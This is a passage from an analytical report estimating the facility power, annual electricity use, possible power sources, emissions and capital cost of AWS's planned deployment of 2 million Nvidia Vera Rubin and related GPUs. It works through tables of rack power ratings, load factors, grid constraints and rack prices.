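| Mix of GPUs | Early delivery | Central | Late delivery |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 135 kW | 140 kW | 142 kW |
| Vera Rubin rack | 180 kW | 190 kW | 227 kW |
| 72 Rubin Ultra packages | 190 kW | 227 kW | 227 kW |
| Other IT equipment | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| PUE | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
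| **IT power** | **4.9 GW** | **5.9 GW** | **7.1 GW** |
| **Facility power** | **5.3 GW** | **6.7 GW** | **8.8 GW** |

The low estimate uses 180 kW for the Vera Rubin rack, the bottom of the range that Chu and colleagues give. It also assumes that all the sites reach AWS's target PUE, while the high estimate assumes that they do no better than London. The inputs are unlikely to be all favourable or all unfavourable, so the true figure is probably well above the low estimate and well below the high one.

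The actual power could still fall outside the estimated range. If Nvidia kept the original four-die Rubin Ultra and it drew 300 kW per 72 packages, the high estimate would rise to 10.2 GW.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where better information would help most.

| Input changed | Range tested | Facility power | Difference |
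|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack power | 180 to 227 kW | 6.5 to 7.6 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Rubin Ultra power per 72 packages | 150 to 300 kW | 6.2 to 7.2 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Mix of GPUs | Early to late delivery | 6.2 to 7.2 GW | 1.0 GW |
| PUE | 1.08 to 1.23 | 6.3 to 7.2 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Other IT equipment | 5 to 15% | 6.4 to 7.0 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Blackwell Ultra rack power | 135 to 155 kW | 6.7 to 6.8 GW | 0.1 GW |

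The power setting of the Vera Rubin racks affects the estimate most, because Rubin makes up 70 percent of the central mix. Rubin Ultra has nearly as large an effect despite its 20 percent share, because the range of its possible power ratings is so wide. In the late-delivery mix, where half the GPUs are Rubin Ultras, its rating would become the largest uncertainty. Better data on Blackwell Ultra would hardly change the estimate.

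### Rated power and actual draw

The estimates so far use rated power, which can differ from what a rack draws in operation. Nvidia defines TDP as a level for planning infrastructure and cautions that it is not a prediction of the power a workload will use. A rack can briefly exceed its rating. Lenovo, for example, gives a peak of 155 kW for a 135 kW rack. Average power over a day or a month will usually be below the rating.

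Rated power remains the best basis for sizing the data centers. Measurements from AWS's own racks would be more useful, but AWS has not disclosed any for this deployment, and it began renting out these racks too recently to have a representative record. Nvidia notes in its power-management guide that a Vera Rubin rack can draw less power than is reserved for it, but gives no measured average under load.

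The type of workload affects how close a site's power draw comes to its rated power. In a large training job, thousands of GPUs compute and exchange results in step, so their demand tends to rise and fall together. According to Lockwood, Nvidia's planned Kyber power equipment includes battery units that protect the electrical supply from these rapid swings. Inference for many separate customers is less synchronized, so one rack's peak can coincide with another's lull.

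### Fitting more GPUs into the same power

Nvidia's power-management system, DSX MaxLPS, takes advantage of this unevenness. A data center normally reserves enough power for every rack's credible peak, and much of it goes unused. MaxLPS includes software that monitors GPUs and racks and reallocates unused power to other GPUs and racks, while keeping the total within a fixed limit. It also uses 45°C cooling water, which leaves more of the site's power for computing. Nvidia claims that the software and cooling together let operators fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same site power.

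AWS has announced a fixed number of GPUs, so the saving would reduce the power this deployment needs. At MaxP, 2 million Rubins would need about 7.9 GW of facility power with the central allowances for other equipment and cooling. If Nvidia's 40 percent is relative to a site designed for MaxP, which its guide implies but does not state, the full gain would cut this to about 5.6 GW. The same GPUs would need 6.6 GW at MaxQ without MaxLPS. Applying the full 40 percent to the MaxQ estimate would therefore overstate the saving, because MaxQ already provides part of it.

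The 40 percent figure is Nvidia's maximum, and Nvidia sells more GPUs when each site can hold more of them. Nvidia says that training leaves less spare power than inference, that the building must support 45°C cooling, and that operators should plan for the larger number of racks from the start. It also advises sizing the local wiring and cooling at each rack for MaxP, so the savings come mainly from the site's total power and central cooling plant. AWS designs its own data centers and may use only some of these methods, or its own equivalents.

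### Comparison with published site designs

Several companies have published the power and GPU count for a whole site or building block. Scaling those figures to 2 million GPUs gives a check that does not depend on the rack ratings chosen above. The designs are for Vera Rubin, with two possible exceptions: Nvidia's example site may use an older rack, and the Portsmouth campus will hold more than one generation.

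| Design | Published size | Power per GPU | Scaled to 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's example site | 110,592 GPUs in about 263 MW | 2.4 kW | 4.8 GW |
| Nvidia's 100 MW "AI factory" | 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW | 2.5 kW | 5.0 GW |
| Portsmouth campus | 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 GW | 2.8 kW | 5.7 GW |
| Siemens reference design | About 36,900 GPUs in 103 MW of IT power | 2.8 kW | 5.6 GW of IT power |
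| Supermicro building block | 1,152 GPUs in 5 MW | 4.3 kW | 8.7 GW |

The lowest two figures assume power management. Nvidia states this assumption for its 100 MW design but does not say whether the 100 MW covers the whole facility or only the IT equipment. If it covers only the IT equipment, a PUE of 1.14 would raise the 5.0 GW estimate to 5.7 GW. The example site's 263 MW includes cooling for both the computing halls and the central equipment, so it needs little adjustment.

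The Siemens result is probably the closest match to the method used here. It gives 5.6 GW of IT power, close to the central estimate of 5.9 GW. Multiplying by AWS's average PUE raises it to 6.4 GW. The GPU count again assumes 16 racks per group.

Supermicro, which makes servers and cooling systems, sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Sixteen racks at that rating draw 3.6 MW, which leaves 1.4 MW of the 5 MW for other equipment, cooling and any safety margin. Supermicro has good reason to plan for the worst case because it has to guarantee that its cooling works. AWS would probably plan less cautiously across dozens of buildings than Supermicro does for a single block.

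The comparison supports an estimate between 5 and 7 GW more strongly than one near 9 GW. It also suggests that, if AWS manages power across each site, 6.7 GW is slightly more likely to be too high than too low. The central estimate still uses rated power because AWS has not shown that it can achieve Nvidia's savings with its own buildings and customers.

### Common errors

With central allowances, the formula gives 6.6 GW for 2 million Rubins at MaxQ. The most common mistakes come from combining figures that measure different things.

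| Error | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Using chip power alone | 3.6 GW | Leaves out the rest of the rack, other IT equipment and cooling |
| Treating IT power as facility power | 5.8 GW | Leaves out cooling and electrical losses |
| Applying PUE twice | 7.5 GW | Counts cooling and losses twice |
| Using the 330 kW power-supply capacity | 11.5 GW | Treats the most the supplies can deliver as the rack's demand |

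The mistake of applying PUE twice is easiest to make with figures for whole sites. Nvidia's 240 MW for its example halls already includes cooling, so multiplying it by 1.14 would be wrong. The 103 MW in the Siemens design is IT power and does need the multiplication. If the 4.25 GW for Portsmouth is IT power, the whole campus would need about 14 percent more at a PUE of 1.14.

A similar mistake can make an electricity estimate too low. Power-managed designs have a low power figure per rack partly because they assume many racks will run below their limits. Starting from 156 kW per rack and then applying a load factor based on the full rating subtracts some of the same idle capacity twice.

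## Estimating the electricity and where it could come from

With all 2 million GPUs running, the deployment would use about 44 TWh of electricity a year. That is about 1 percent of US consumption and roughly half of what Amazon's data centers appear to have used in 2025. The calculation starts from the central estimate of 6.7 GW of facility power:

*Annual energy in TWh = facility power in GW × 8.76 × load factor*

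With a load factor of 0.75, the sites would draw about 5 GW on average.

### Choosing the load factor

AWS has not published a load factor for its GPUs, so the 0.75 is based on measurements from elsewhere. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif et al., 2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, while it trained models. The server was rated at 10.2 kW but never drew more than about 8.4 kW, even when its GPUs were almost fully busy, which suggests a ceiling of about 0.82 on the load factor. Some GPUs will also be idle between jobs or waiting for repair. If this reduces average power by another tenth, the load factor is 0.74.

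Rubin could run closer to its rated power than the H100 did. The MaxQ limit is well below what the package could draw, so a busy GPU may run near that limit for hours. Customer contracts also suggest heavy use. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that customers were reserving most AI capacity for at least five years, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. But under such contracts AWS gets paid whether or not customers keep the GPUs busy, and inference demand falls when users are asleep.

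Other analysts use lower figures. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumed 50 percent in its 2024 report on US data centers, though an industry-wide average has to include half-full buildings and lightly used company servers. *Powering AI*, a Barclays research note by Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), assumed 70 percent for Amazon. A range of 60 to 85 percent seems wide enough for a fleet of mostly new GPUs.

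| Facility power | Load factor 0.6 | Load factor 0.75 | Load factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 GW (low) | 28 TWh | 35 TWh | 39 TWh |
| 6.7 GW (central) | 35 TWh | 44 TWh | 50 TWh |
| 8.8 GW (high) | 46 TWh | 58 TWh | 66 TWh |

The GPUs would first use the full 44 TWh a year in 2029. If AWS installs them at an even pace from January 2027 to December 2028, an average of a quarter of them would be running during 2027, using about 11 TWh. In 2028 the average would be three quarters, using about 33 TWh.

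### How large is 44 TWh?

The United States used about 4,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. The 33 TWh estimated for 2028 would be 6 to 10 percent of that projection if all the GPUs were in the US.

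Some of the GPUs will probably be outside the US. About 86 percent of the data-center capacity that Amazon had built for itself by early 2026 was in the US, according to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026). If the GPUs are split the same way, they would use about 38 TWh a year in the US and 6 TWh elsewhere.

Grid power supplied to US data centers reached 64.4 GW in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, according to *Discussing data centers' grid impacts with Amazon Web Services* (Testa, 2026). Drawing that much power nonstop would use 564 TWh a year, close to the top of Lawrence Berkeley's range for 2028, so the figure is probably peak demand or capacity rather than average use. It should therefore be compared with the 5.8 GW of facility power that AWS would need in the US, which is about 9 percent of the total.

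The deployment is much larger relative to AI chips alone. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the chips' own power by 2.5 to cover everything around them, while the method used here gives a multiplier of about 1.8 for Rubin at MaxQ. Under Epoch's method, 2 million Rubins would need 9 GW, or 30 percent of its total.

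### Amazon's electricity use, from its water use

Amazon does not disclose how much electricity its data centers use, but its water figures are enough to estimate it. According to Amazon, the data centers withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) of water in 2025, or 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's *Water stewardship* defines that ratio as water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of IT load. Dividing the total withdrawal by the ratio gives 79 TWh for the IT equipment, and multiplying by AWS's PUE of 1.14 gives 90 TWh for the whole sites. Thompson and colleagues did the same calculation with a slightly higher PUE and got 91 TWh.

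Because Amazon's two figures are rounded, the total could be anywhere from 85 to 96 TWh. Uncertainty about which buildings the figures cover is a bigger problem. Quartz (2026) reports that the water accounts exclude colocation sites, the third-party buildings where Amazon rents space, which supplied about a fifth of its computing in 2024. Adding them would raise the total to around 112 TWh. But if the 2.5 billion gallons includes some buildings that the efficiency ratio does not, 90 TWh is too high. Thompson and colleagues put Google at 32 TWh and Microsoft at 30 TWh for 2024, and the Amazon figure is so much higher that it should be treated with some caution.

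If 90 TWh is about right, the 2 million GPUs would add half as much again to Amazon's data-center electricity use.

### Fitting the GPUs into AWS's expansion

Spread over two years, 6.7 GW is about 3.4 GW a year, and AWS has already built faster than that. Amazon announced with its results that AWS had added 3.8 GW in the year to autumn 2025, and it gives a figure of 3.9 GW for calendar 2025. More than 1.2 GW of this came in the fourth quarter alone, according to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*. That is a pace of nearly 5 GW a year.

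However, the GPUs will use only part of the new capacity. Jassy said in October 2025 that AWS would double its power capacity by the end of 2027, and he repeated the plan in July 2026. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* quotes him as expecting "double the power capacity by the end of 2027 that we had in 2025". Converting that increase into gigawatts requires the 2025 total, which Amazon has not published.

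Jassy's other remarks imply a minimum for AWS's total power capacity. In October 2025 AWS had twice its 2022 capacity, according to the call quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*. Half of its capacity had therefore been added since 2022, including 3.8 GW in the latest 12 months, so the total was at least 7.6 GW, or 8.8 GW by the end of the year. The true figure is higher because AWS also expanded in 2023 and 2024.

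Thompson and colleagues estimate about 13 GW of IT capacity, or 15 GW for whole sites, but this depends on their assumption of 70 percent utilization. S&P Global gives only 7.2 GW of IT capacity for early 2026, counting just the sites Amazon built itself. That is less than the average IT load of 9 GW implied by the water figures, so either Amazon must lease a lot of space or the water method must overstate its electricity use. This report estimates 10 to 15 GW at the end of 2025.

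Doubling would then add 10 to 15 GW during 2026 and 2027. If AWS kept that pace in 2028, it would add 15 to 22 GW over the three years, but the known claims on that capacity are large.

| Use | Facility power by the end of 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million GPUs from the August plan | 6.7 GW | Central estimate |
| 1 million GPUs from the March plan | About 3 GW | Blackwell and Rubin at 2.4 to 3.3 kW per GPU |
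| Trainium for OpenAI | About 2 GW | Commitment that starts in 2027 |
| Trainium for Anthropic | Up to 5 GW | No published date for the full amount |
| Ordinary cloud servers | 1.5 to 2.5 GW | Assumed growth of 10 percent a year |
| **Total** | **Up to about 19 GW** | |

The two Trainium commitments come from Amazon's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). AWS may already have been running part of Anthropic's share before 2026, and some of the rest could come after 2028. The table leaves out other customers that rent Trainium. The row for ordinary servers assumes that the 2022 fleet, half the size of the 2025 fleet, did very little AI work and has grown slowly since.

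AI is also increasing demand for ordinary servers. Jassy said in July that AI agents mostly use CPUs to run tools, and that much of the reinforcement learning after a model's initial training also mostly uses CPUs. Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own CPU. At an assumed 5 watts per core, including memory and cooling, 50 million cores would need 0.25 GW, less than a tenth of what one large GPU customer can need.

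The total of 19 GW is within the 15 to 22 GW that AWS might add, with little to spare. If AWS's real size is near the bottom of the estimated range, it will have to speed up in 2028, replace older servers or make some customers wait. Installing the chips looks easier. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) covers the call on which Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds by October 2026. At that rate, 2 million would take less than 11 months if AWS installed nothing else. However, most of its recent accelerators were Trainiums, and the number of chips is a poor guide to the power they need.

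### Buying electricity and getting it to the site

A data center needs power plants to generate its electricity and wires that can carry its full load at every hour. A *power purchase agreement* covers only the generation. The buyer agrees to pay for a plant's output, often for 15 or 20 years, and the plant usually feeds that output into the public grid. The data center may be hundreds of miles away and still needs its own grid connection. On a windless night, it may run on electricity from a gas plant that its owner has no contract with.

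Amazon's contract with Talen Energy shows the difference. In 2024 Amazon bought a data-center campus beside Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and planned to draw power directly from the plant, called a *behind the meter* arrangement. According to S&P Global, regulators blocked it over the effect on other customers. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen then signed a 20-year contract for 1,920 MW delivered over the public grid, and Amazon may also use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. (S&P Global incorrectly dates the contract to June 2024.) The plant produces the same electricity either way, but under the new contract the grid operator has to plan for the campus as a customer.

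Amazon's best-known energy figure is also about contracts. It has backed 42 GW of carbon-free projects and says that renewable sources matched all the electricity it used in 2025. Matching means the projects generated as many kilowatt-hours over the year as Amazon consumed, though not necessarily during the same hours or on the same grids.

The 42 GW is the projects' combined maximum output, and many are not finished. Amazon says they will eventually generate as much electricity each year as 13 million US homes use. At about 10.5 MWh per home, that is roughly 135 TWh, an average of 16 GW. If data-center electricity use doubles along with capacity, from 90 to 180 TWh, Amazon will need about a third more generation than these projects will supply to keep matching it, not counting its warehouses and offices.

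### The possible sources of supply

AWS has not said which plants will supply the 2 million GPUs, and in most places they will run on whatever the local grid uses. Its energy contracts give some idea of what power supply it could add and when.

| Source | Size for Amazon | Timing | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Must carry most of the 6.7 GW | Often two to five years, longer where lines are full | High once the line is live |
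| Utility contracts with new gas plants | About 2.4 GW in Indiana | Growing into the early 2030s | High, if the plants arrive on time |
| On-site generation | 73 MW at one site in Ohio | About one to three years | Depends on spare units and gas supply |
| Existing nuclear plants | 1.9 GW from Talen, up to 1.2 GW from Vistra | Talen's full amount by 2032 | High, apart from refuelling |
| Small reactors | 0.3 GW at first, more than 5 GW planned | 2030s | Low until the first one runs |
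| Wind and solar with batteries | Most of the 42 GW portfolio | One to three years to build, after grid approval | Good for hours, poor for days |

**Gas.** In November 2025 the parent company of NIPSCO, an Indiana utility, agreed to build about 2.6 GW of gas plants and 400 MW of batteries for Amazon's data centers. In deals like this, a utility builds and runs the plants, and the customer pays for them through a long contract. Gas plants can run day and night, so about 6 GW of them, with some spare, could cover the average load of all 2 million GPUs, but getting turbines soon enough is difficult.

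**On-site generation.** Gas engines, small turbines and fuel cells can start before a grid connection is ready, which makes them popular with developers who need power quickly. Ohio regulators approved 73 MW of fuel cells for an AWS site in 2025. That would cover about 1 percent of the power the deployment needs, so AWS would need dozens of similar projects to make on-site generation its main source. AWS also has less reason to use on-site power than newer companies, since it has been securing grid connections for two decades.

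At a typical 90 percent of full output, Talen's 1,920 MW of nuclear power would provide about 15 TWh a year, a third of what the GPUs need. Vistra's contract covers up to 1.2 GW from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, or up to about 9 TWh more a year. S&P Global describes it as a behind-the-meter deal for a planned campus next door. Both contracts are for electricity from existing reactors that already had users, so other plants will have to generate more to replace it.

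**Small reactors.** Amazon has invested in X-energy, which designs small modular reactors, and more than 5 GW of Amazon's future nuclear supply depends on the company. The initial project, in Washington state, has four reactors totaling 320 MW and could grow to 12 reactors and 960 MW. X-energy has yet to run a commercial reactor, and the Washington project is due in the 2030s, so its reactors will not supply power in 2027 or 2028. By the time the project opens, AWS may be replacing the earliest of these GPUs, since Amazon puts the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years.

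Solar accounts for more than half of Amazon's utility-scale portfolio and is quick to build. Supplying 44 TWh a year from solar alone would take about 20 GW of panels averaging 25 percent of their capacity. To keep 5 GW running through 15 hours without much sun, AWS would also need about 75 GWh of batteries, which would still run out during a week of cloud. In practice, solar reduces the fuel burned elsewhere on the grid, and gas, nuclear or hydro plants supply the power when solar output is low.

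### Queues, equipment and rules

Large customers have requested far more power than they are likely to use. By the end of 2025, they had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 200 GW, over twice its record peak demand. Many developers request power in several places but intend to build in only one. Data-center requests to AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a tariff that required applicants to commit money.

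New power plants go through a separate queue, and Lawrence Berkeley found that those completed in recent years had typically taken about five years from applying for a connection to starting up. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had sold nearly all the turbines it could deliver through 2028. Buyers of large transformers were waiting about two and a half years on average in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A turbine or large transformer ordered in August 2026, when AWS announced its plan, would have little chance of being in use for this deployment before late 2028. AWS buys equipment for many sites at once and may hold earlier orders, but it has not said so.

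PJM matters most to Amazon because it runs the grid in Northern Virginia, which Amazon calls its largest region by IT load, as well as in Pennsylvania and much of Ohio. PJM's December 2025 auction to secure generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of the grid's reliability target. That gap happens to be almost exactly the size of the AWS deployment. The target includes a large reserve, so a shortfall does not mean blackouts, but it makes grid operators less willing to accept new loads that cannot reduce their demand in an emergency.

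Federal regulators have been working on rules for how such loads connect to the grid. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider standard terms for customers above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission lines. States had mostly handled these connections until then, and some objected to giving up control. In December FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Amazon's original Talen deal had failed over this issue. Clearer rules could make similar projects easier to plan, but they would not add turbines or transmission lines. AWS would also have arranged most sites for 2027 before any new terms could apply.

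State tariffs decide who pays if a data center uses less power than its owner requested. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a new data center above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Virginia regulators approved a similar customer class for Dominion Energy, with minimum payments and 14-year contracts starting in 2027. Without such terms, if a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, it has to recover the cost from its other customers.

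Amazon says it pays the full electricity costs of its data centers. Minimum payments make that claim more credible for local wires and substations, but they do less to address the wholesale market, where a shortage raises prices for all buyers, including households. The tariffs probably help AWS on balance, because it can afford the commitments and some of the developers ahead of it in the queue cannot.

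### Will power delay the GPUs?

The best reason to expect a delay is how long data centers take to build. Jassy said in July that Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before it can install servers there. On that schedule, AWS must start work by the end of 2026 on every building it wants to fill in December 2028. AWS was already short of capacity before the August plan. Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027, and said customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027.

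AWS's own target also points to a limit on supply. One analyst noted on the call that by July, AWS's backlog of contracted work was 2.5 times as large as when it first set out the plan to double by the end of 2027, yet Jassy did not raise the target. A company with that much unmet demand would surely build more by 2027 if it could, so something other than demand must be limiting it. Power is a plausible constraint, and in October 2025 Jassy had described it as perhaps the industry's bottleneck.

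Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that only half of those built will reach their planned power. It concludes that about 25 percent of the planned power will come into use. This estimate is a little low because it excludes power from sites that only partly reach their planned capacity, but even 35 percent would be a poor result.

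Applying that rate to AWS would be a mistake, though, because Uptime's sample includes developers with no customers, no financing and sometimes no utility agreement. AWS has all three and added 3.9 GW in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon has secured more power than any cloud provider except Google, and that AWS will build at least as much capacity as any other provider in each year from 2025 to 2027. These projections come from a model the firm sells, but they fit what Amazon has reported since.

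The GPUs need less than half of the capacity AWS seems likely to add by 2028, so in a shortage AWS could instead delay Trainium, ordinary servers or customers without long contracts. It can also run Rubins at MaxQ, place more of them abroad or retire old machines to free their power. Some of these options cost money, and older halls may lack the liquid cooling that Rubin racks require.

Chip supply may limit AWS more than power does. Jassy told analysts in October 2025 that AWS was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia" and that the industry's bottleneck might later move from power to chips. Nvidia has since run short of GPUs, and each month of delay in its deliveries gives AWS another month to finish its buildings.

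A power shortage seems fairly likely to delay the last part of the deployment but unlikely to stop it. AWS had probably arranged most of its 2027 sites before August, but deployment in the second half of 2028 depends more on turbines, transformers and power lines that are still on order. If AWS ended 2028 with 20 percent less power for these GPUs than it needed, it would have to delay about 400,000 of them, probably by months rather than years. The signs to watch are whether AWS meets its doubling target at the end of 2027 and sets a new one for 2028.

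### Emissions

Generating 44 TWh for the GPUs each year would emit roughly 16 to 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether the electricity came from the average US grid mix or from new gas plants.

| Supply | Emissions per MWh | Per year at 44 TWh | Range for 28 to 66 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US grid | About 0.36 tonnes | 16 million tonnes | 10 to 24 million tonnes |
| Efficient combined-cycle gas plants | About 0.40 tonnes | 18 million tonnes | 11 to 26 million tonnes |
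| Simpler gas turbines and engines | About 0.55 tonnes | 24 million tonnes | 15 to 36 million tonnes |

The first two results are close because the US grid combines coal plants, which emit more than twice as much as efficient gas plants, with nuclear, wind, solar and hydro plants, which emit almost nothing when running. Amazon's figures imply a similar rate for the grid. Amazon says its 42 GW of projects will avoid 48 million tonnes a year, or 0.36 tonnes per MWh if they generate the estimated 135 TWh.

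The table counts only emissions from power plants. Natural gas is mostly methane, which also leaks from wells and pipelines. Each 1 percent of the gas that leaks would add about 11 percent to the gas figures, measured by warming effect over a century. Making the chips and concrete adds further emissions.

Amazon reported emissions of 80.9 million tonnes for the whole company in 2025, including its suppliers, up more than 16 percent in a year. Generating the GPUs' electricity would emit about a fifth as much. Amazon's reported total may rise by much less, because companies can count contracts for clean power when they calculate emissions from the electricity they buy. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity still rose by nearly 34 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global, even though Amazon says it matched all its consumption with renewable energy.

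How much the GPUs add to emissions depends on which plants run because of them. New solar and wind farms built because of Amazon displace fossil fuel, though more at midday than at night. Under the Talen contract, the GPUs would count as almost carbon-free, but Susquehanna was already running before the contract. When AWS takes 1.9 GW of its output, gas or coal plants in PJM usually replace it, so the extra emissions could be closer to the gas rows of the table than to zero.

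## Estimating the capital cost

At late-2026 prices, the 2 million GPUs and the data centers to hold them would cost about $375 billion, with a plausible range of roughly $265 billion to $545 billion. The central estimate works out to $187,000 per GPU, a little over half of which would go to Nvidia.

There are two ways to estimate the total:

*From equipment: cost = racks × price per rack × (1 + share for other IT equipment) + facility power × cost of buildings and power equipment per GW*

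*From capacity: cost = GW × full cost per GW*

The equipment method is very sensitive to the price of a rack. Each additional $1 million per rack adds $27.8 billion across 27,800 racks. In the capacity method, each additional $10 billion per gigawatt adds $67 billion at 6.7 GW.

### What a rack costs

Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) reviewed several purchase orders for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra rack, the GB300 NVL72, in August 2026 and found a price just under $5.0 million, or about $69,000 per GPU. These were small orders, so AWS should pay less. Media reports had put the price at $6 million to $6.5 million. The often-quoted $3 million price is for the older GB200 rack.

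The only prices available for Vera Rubin are analysts' estimates. Morgan Stanley put the rack at $7.8 million, including $2.0 million of memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. The estimate prices each GPU at about $50,000, which is what a customer pays. Nvidia makes a GPU for far less, so some headlines were wrong to call the total the cost of building the rack.

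The brokerage Bernstein arrived at $9.1 million in June 2026. Its breakdown appears in an article by 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*:

| Part of a Vera Rubin rack | Bernstein's estimate |
|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at $55,000, without their memory | $3.96 million |
| 36 Vera CPUs | $0.18 million |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the GPUs | $1.09 million |
| Memory for the CPUs | $0.80 million |
| Flash storage | $1.28 million |
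| Networking | $1.27 million |
| Cooling and power supplies | $0.31 million |

The listed parts add up to $8.9 million, so about $0.2 million falls under smaller items. According to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Bernstein thought the Morgan Stanley figure relied on "stale memory prices". Bernstein expected HBM to rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to $53 in 2027, when Nvidia ships Rubin in volume. For a rack's 20,700 gigabytes, that increase adds about $0.75 million, a little over half the gap between the two estimates.

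TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, expects a Vera Rubin system to sell for about twice as much as a GB300, which implies a price of around $10 million. The estimates here use $9 million, which is also Morgan Stanley's figure plus the 15 percent price rise that Nvidia's customers expect in 2027.

Rubin Ultra's cost is again the least certain. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price equivalent to $10.5 million per 72 packages if the rack is a Kyber with 144. However, the estimate includes only $1.5 million for HBM. If each package holds 1 TB, as in the original design, that is about $10 per gigabyte, a fifth of Bernstein's 2027 price of $53. At Bernstein's price, the rack would cost about $27 million, or $13.6 million per 72 packages.

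### Why prices rose in 2026

Memory accounts for most of the increase. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further 58 to 63 percent in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. AI is part of the cause. The HBM used in GPUs takes up about four times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves memory makers with less capacity for everything else. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's DRAM, have not been able to expand fast enough.

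Vera Rubin racks also contain more memory than GB200 racks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* estimates that the CPU memory in each rack is worth three times as much, and that each rack has at least $1 million of flash storage, while GB200 racks had almost none.

In August 2026, the companies that assemble Nvidia servers told large customers that prices would rise by more than 15 percent in many cases, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Chu and colleagues were therefore only partly right in February, when they expected Nvidia to shield its customers from memory prices because it buys in bulk and can negotiate long-term terms. The price increase applies to Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems shipped from early 2027, so it would cover most of the AWS deployment. Fifteen percent of $7.8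 million is about $1.2 million, almost exactly the amount by which Bernstein's memory estimate exceeds Morgan Stanley's.

Nvidia has absorbed some of the cost. It expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the end of fiscal 2027, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. It planned to bring the margin back up to between 72 and 73 percent in fiscal 2028, partly through the higher prices. Memory costs also led Amazon to add $20 billion to its 2026 capital plan, Fierce Network reported in July.

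The Japanese bank Nomura expects AI server shipments to rise 54 percent in 2027 and revenue to rise 143 percent, to about $886 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*. Average revenue per server would therefore rise 58 percent. Nomura attributes this to more expensive products and higher component prices, so the same server would not necessarily cost 58 percent more. In July, Nomura had expected 2027 revenue to grow by only 76 percent, according to 卜, in *野村反驳“半导体见顶论*.

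TrendForce expects shipments of NVL72 racks to rise by more than 50 percent in 2027 and their value to rise by 214 percent, to over $710 billion. This forecast also implies higher prices, with the average rack costing up to 2.1 times as much as in 2026, mainly because Vera Rubin will replace GB300. The increase is larger than Nomura's because TrendForce counts only Nvidia's racks, where the change of generation has the most effect.

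Memory prices could rise or fall before AWS pays for the last GPUs. TrendForce (2026) predicted in July that flash supply would ease in the second half of 2027. If flash prices halved, a Rubin rack would cost about $0.6 million less, saving AWS about $18 billion across 27,800 racks. But AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said in December that some memory suppliers expect shortages to last through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026).

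### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs per gigawatt vary mostly because some refer to IT power and others to facility power, and some leave out the chips.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | Kind of GW | Chips included? | Applied to the AWS deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, June 2026 | $47.3 billion | Facility | Yes | $317 billion |
| Huang, August 2026 | $60 billion | Not stated | Yes, judging by its size | $353 billion if IT, $402 billion if facility |
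| Nvidia's Portsmouth guarantee, August 2026 | Up to $24.7 billion | IT | No | Up to $145 billion for buildings and power |

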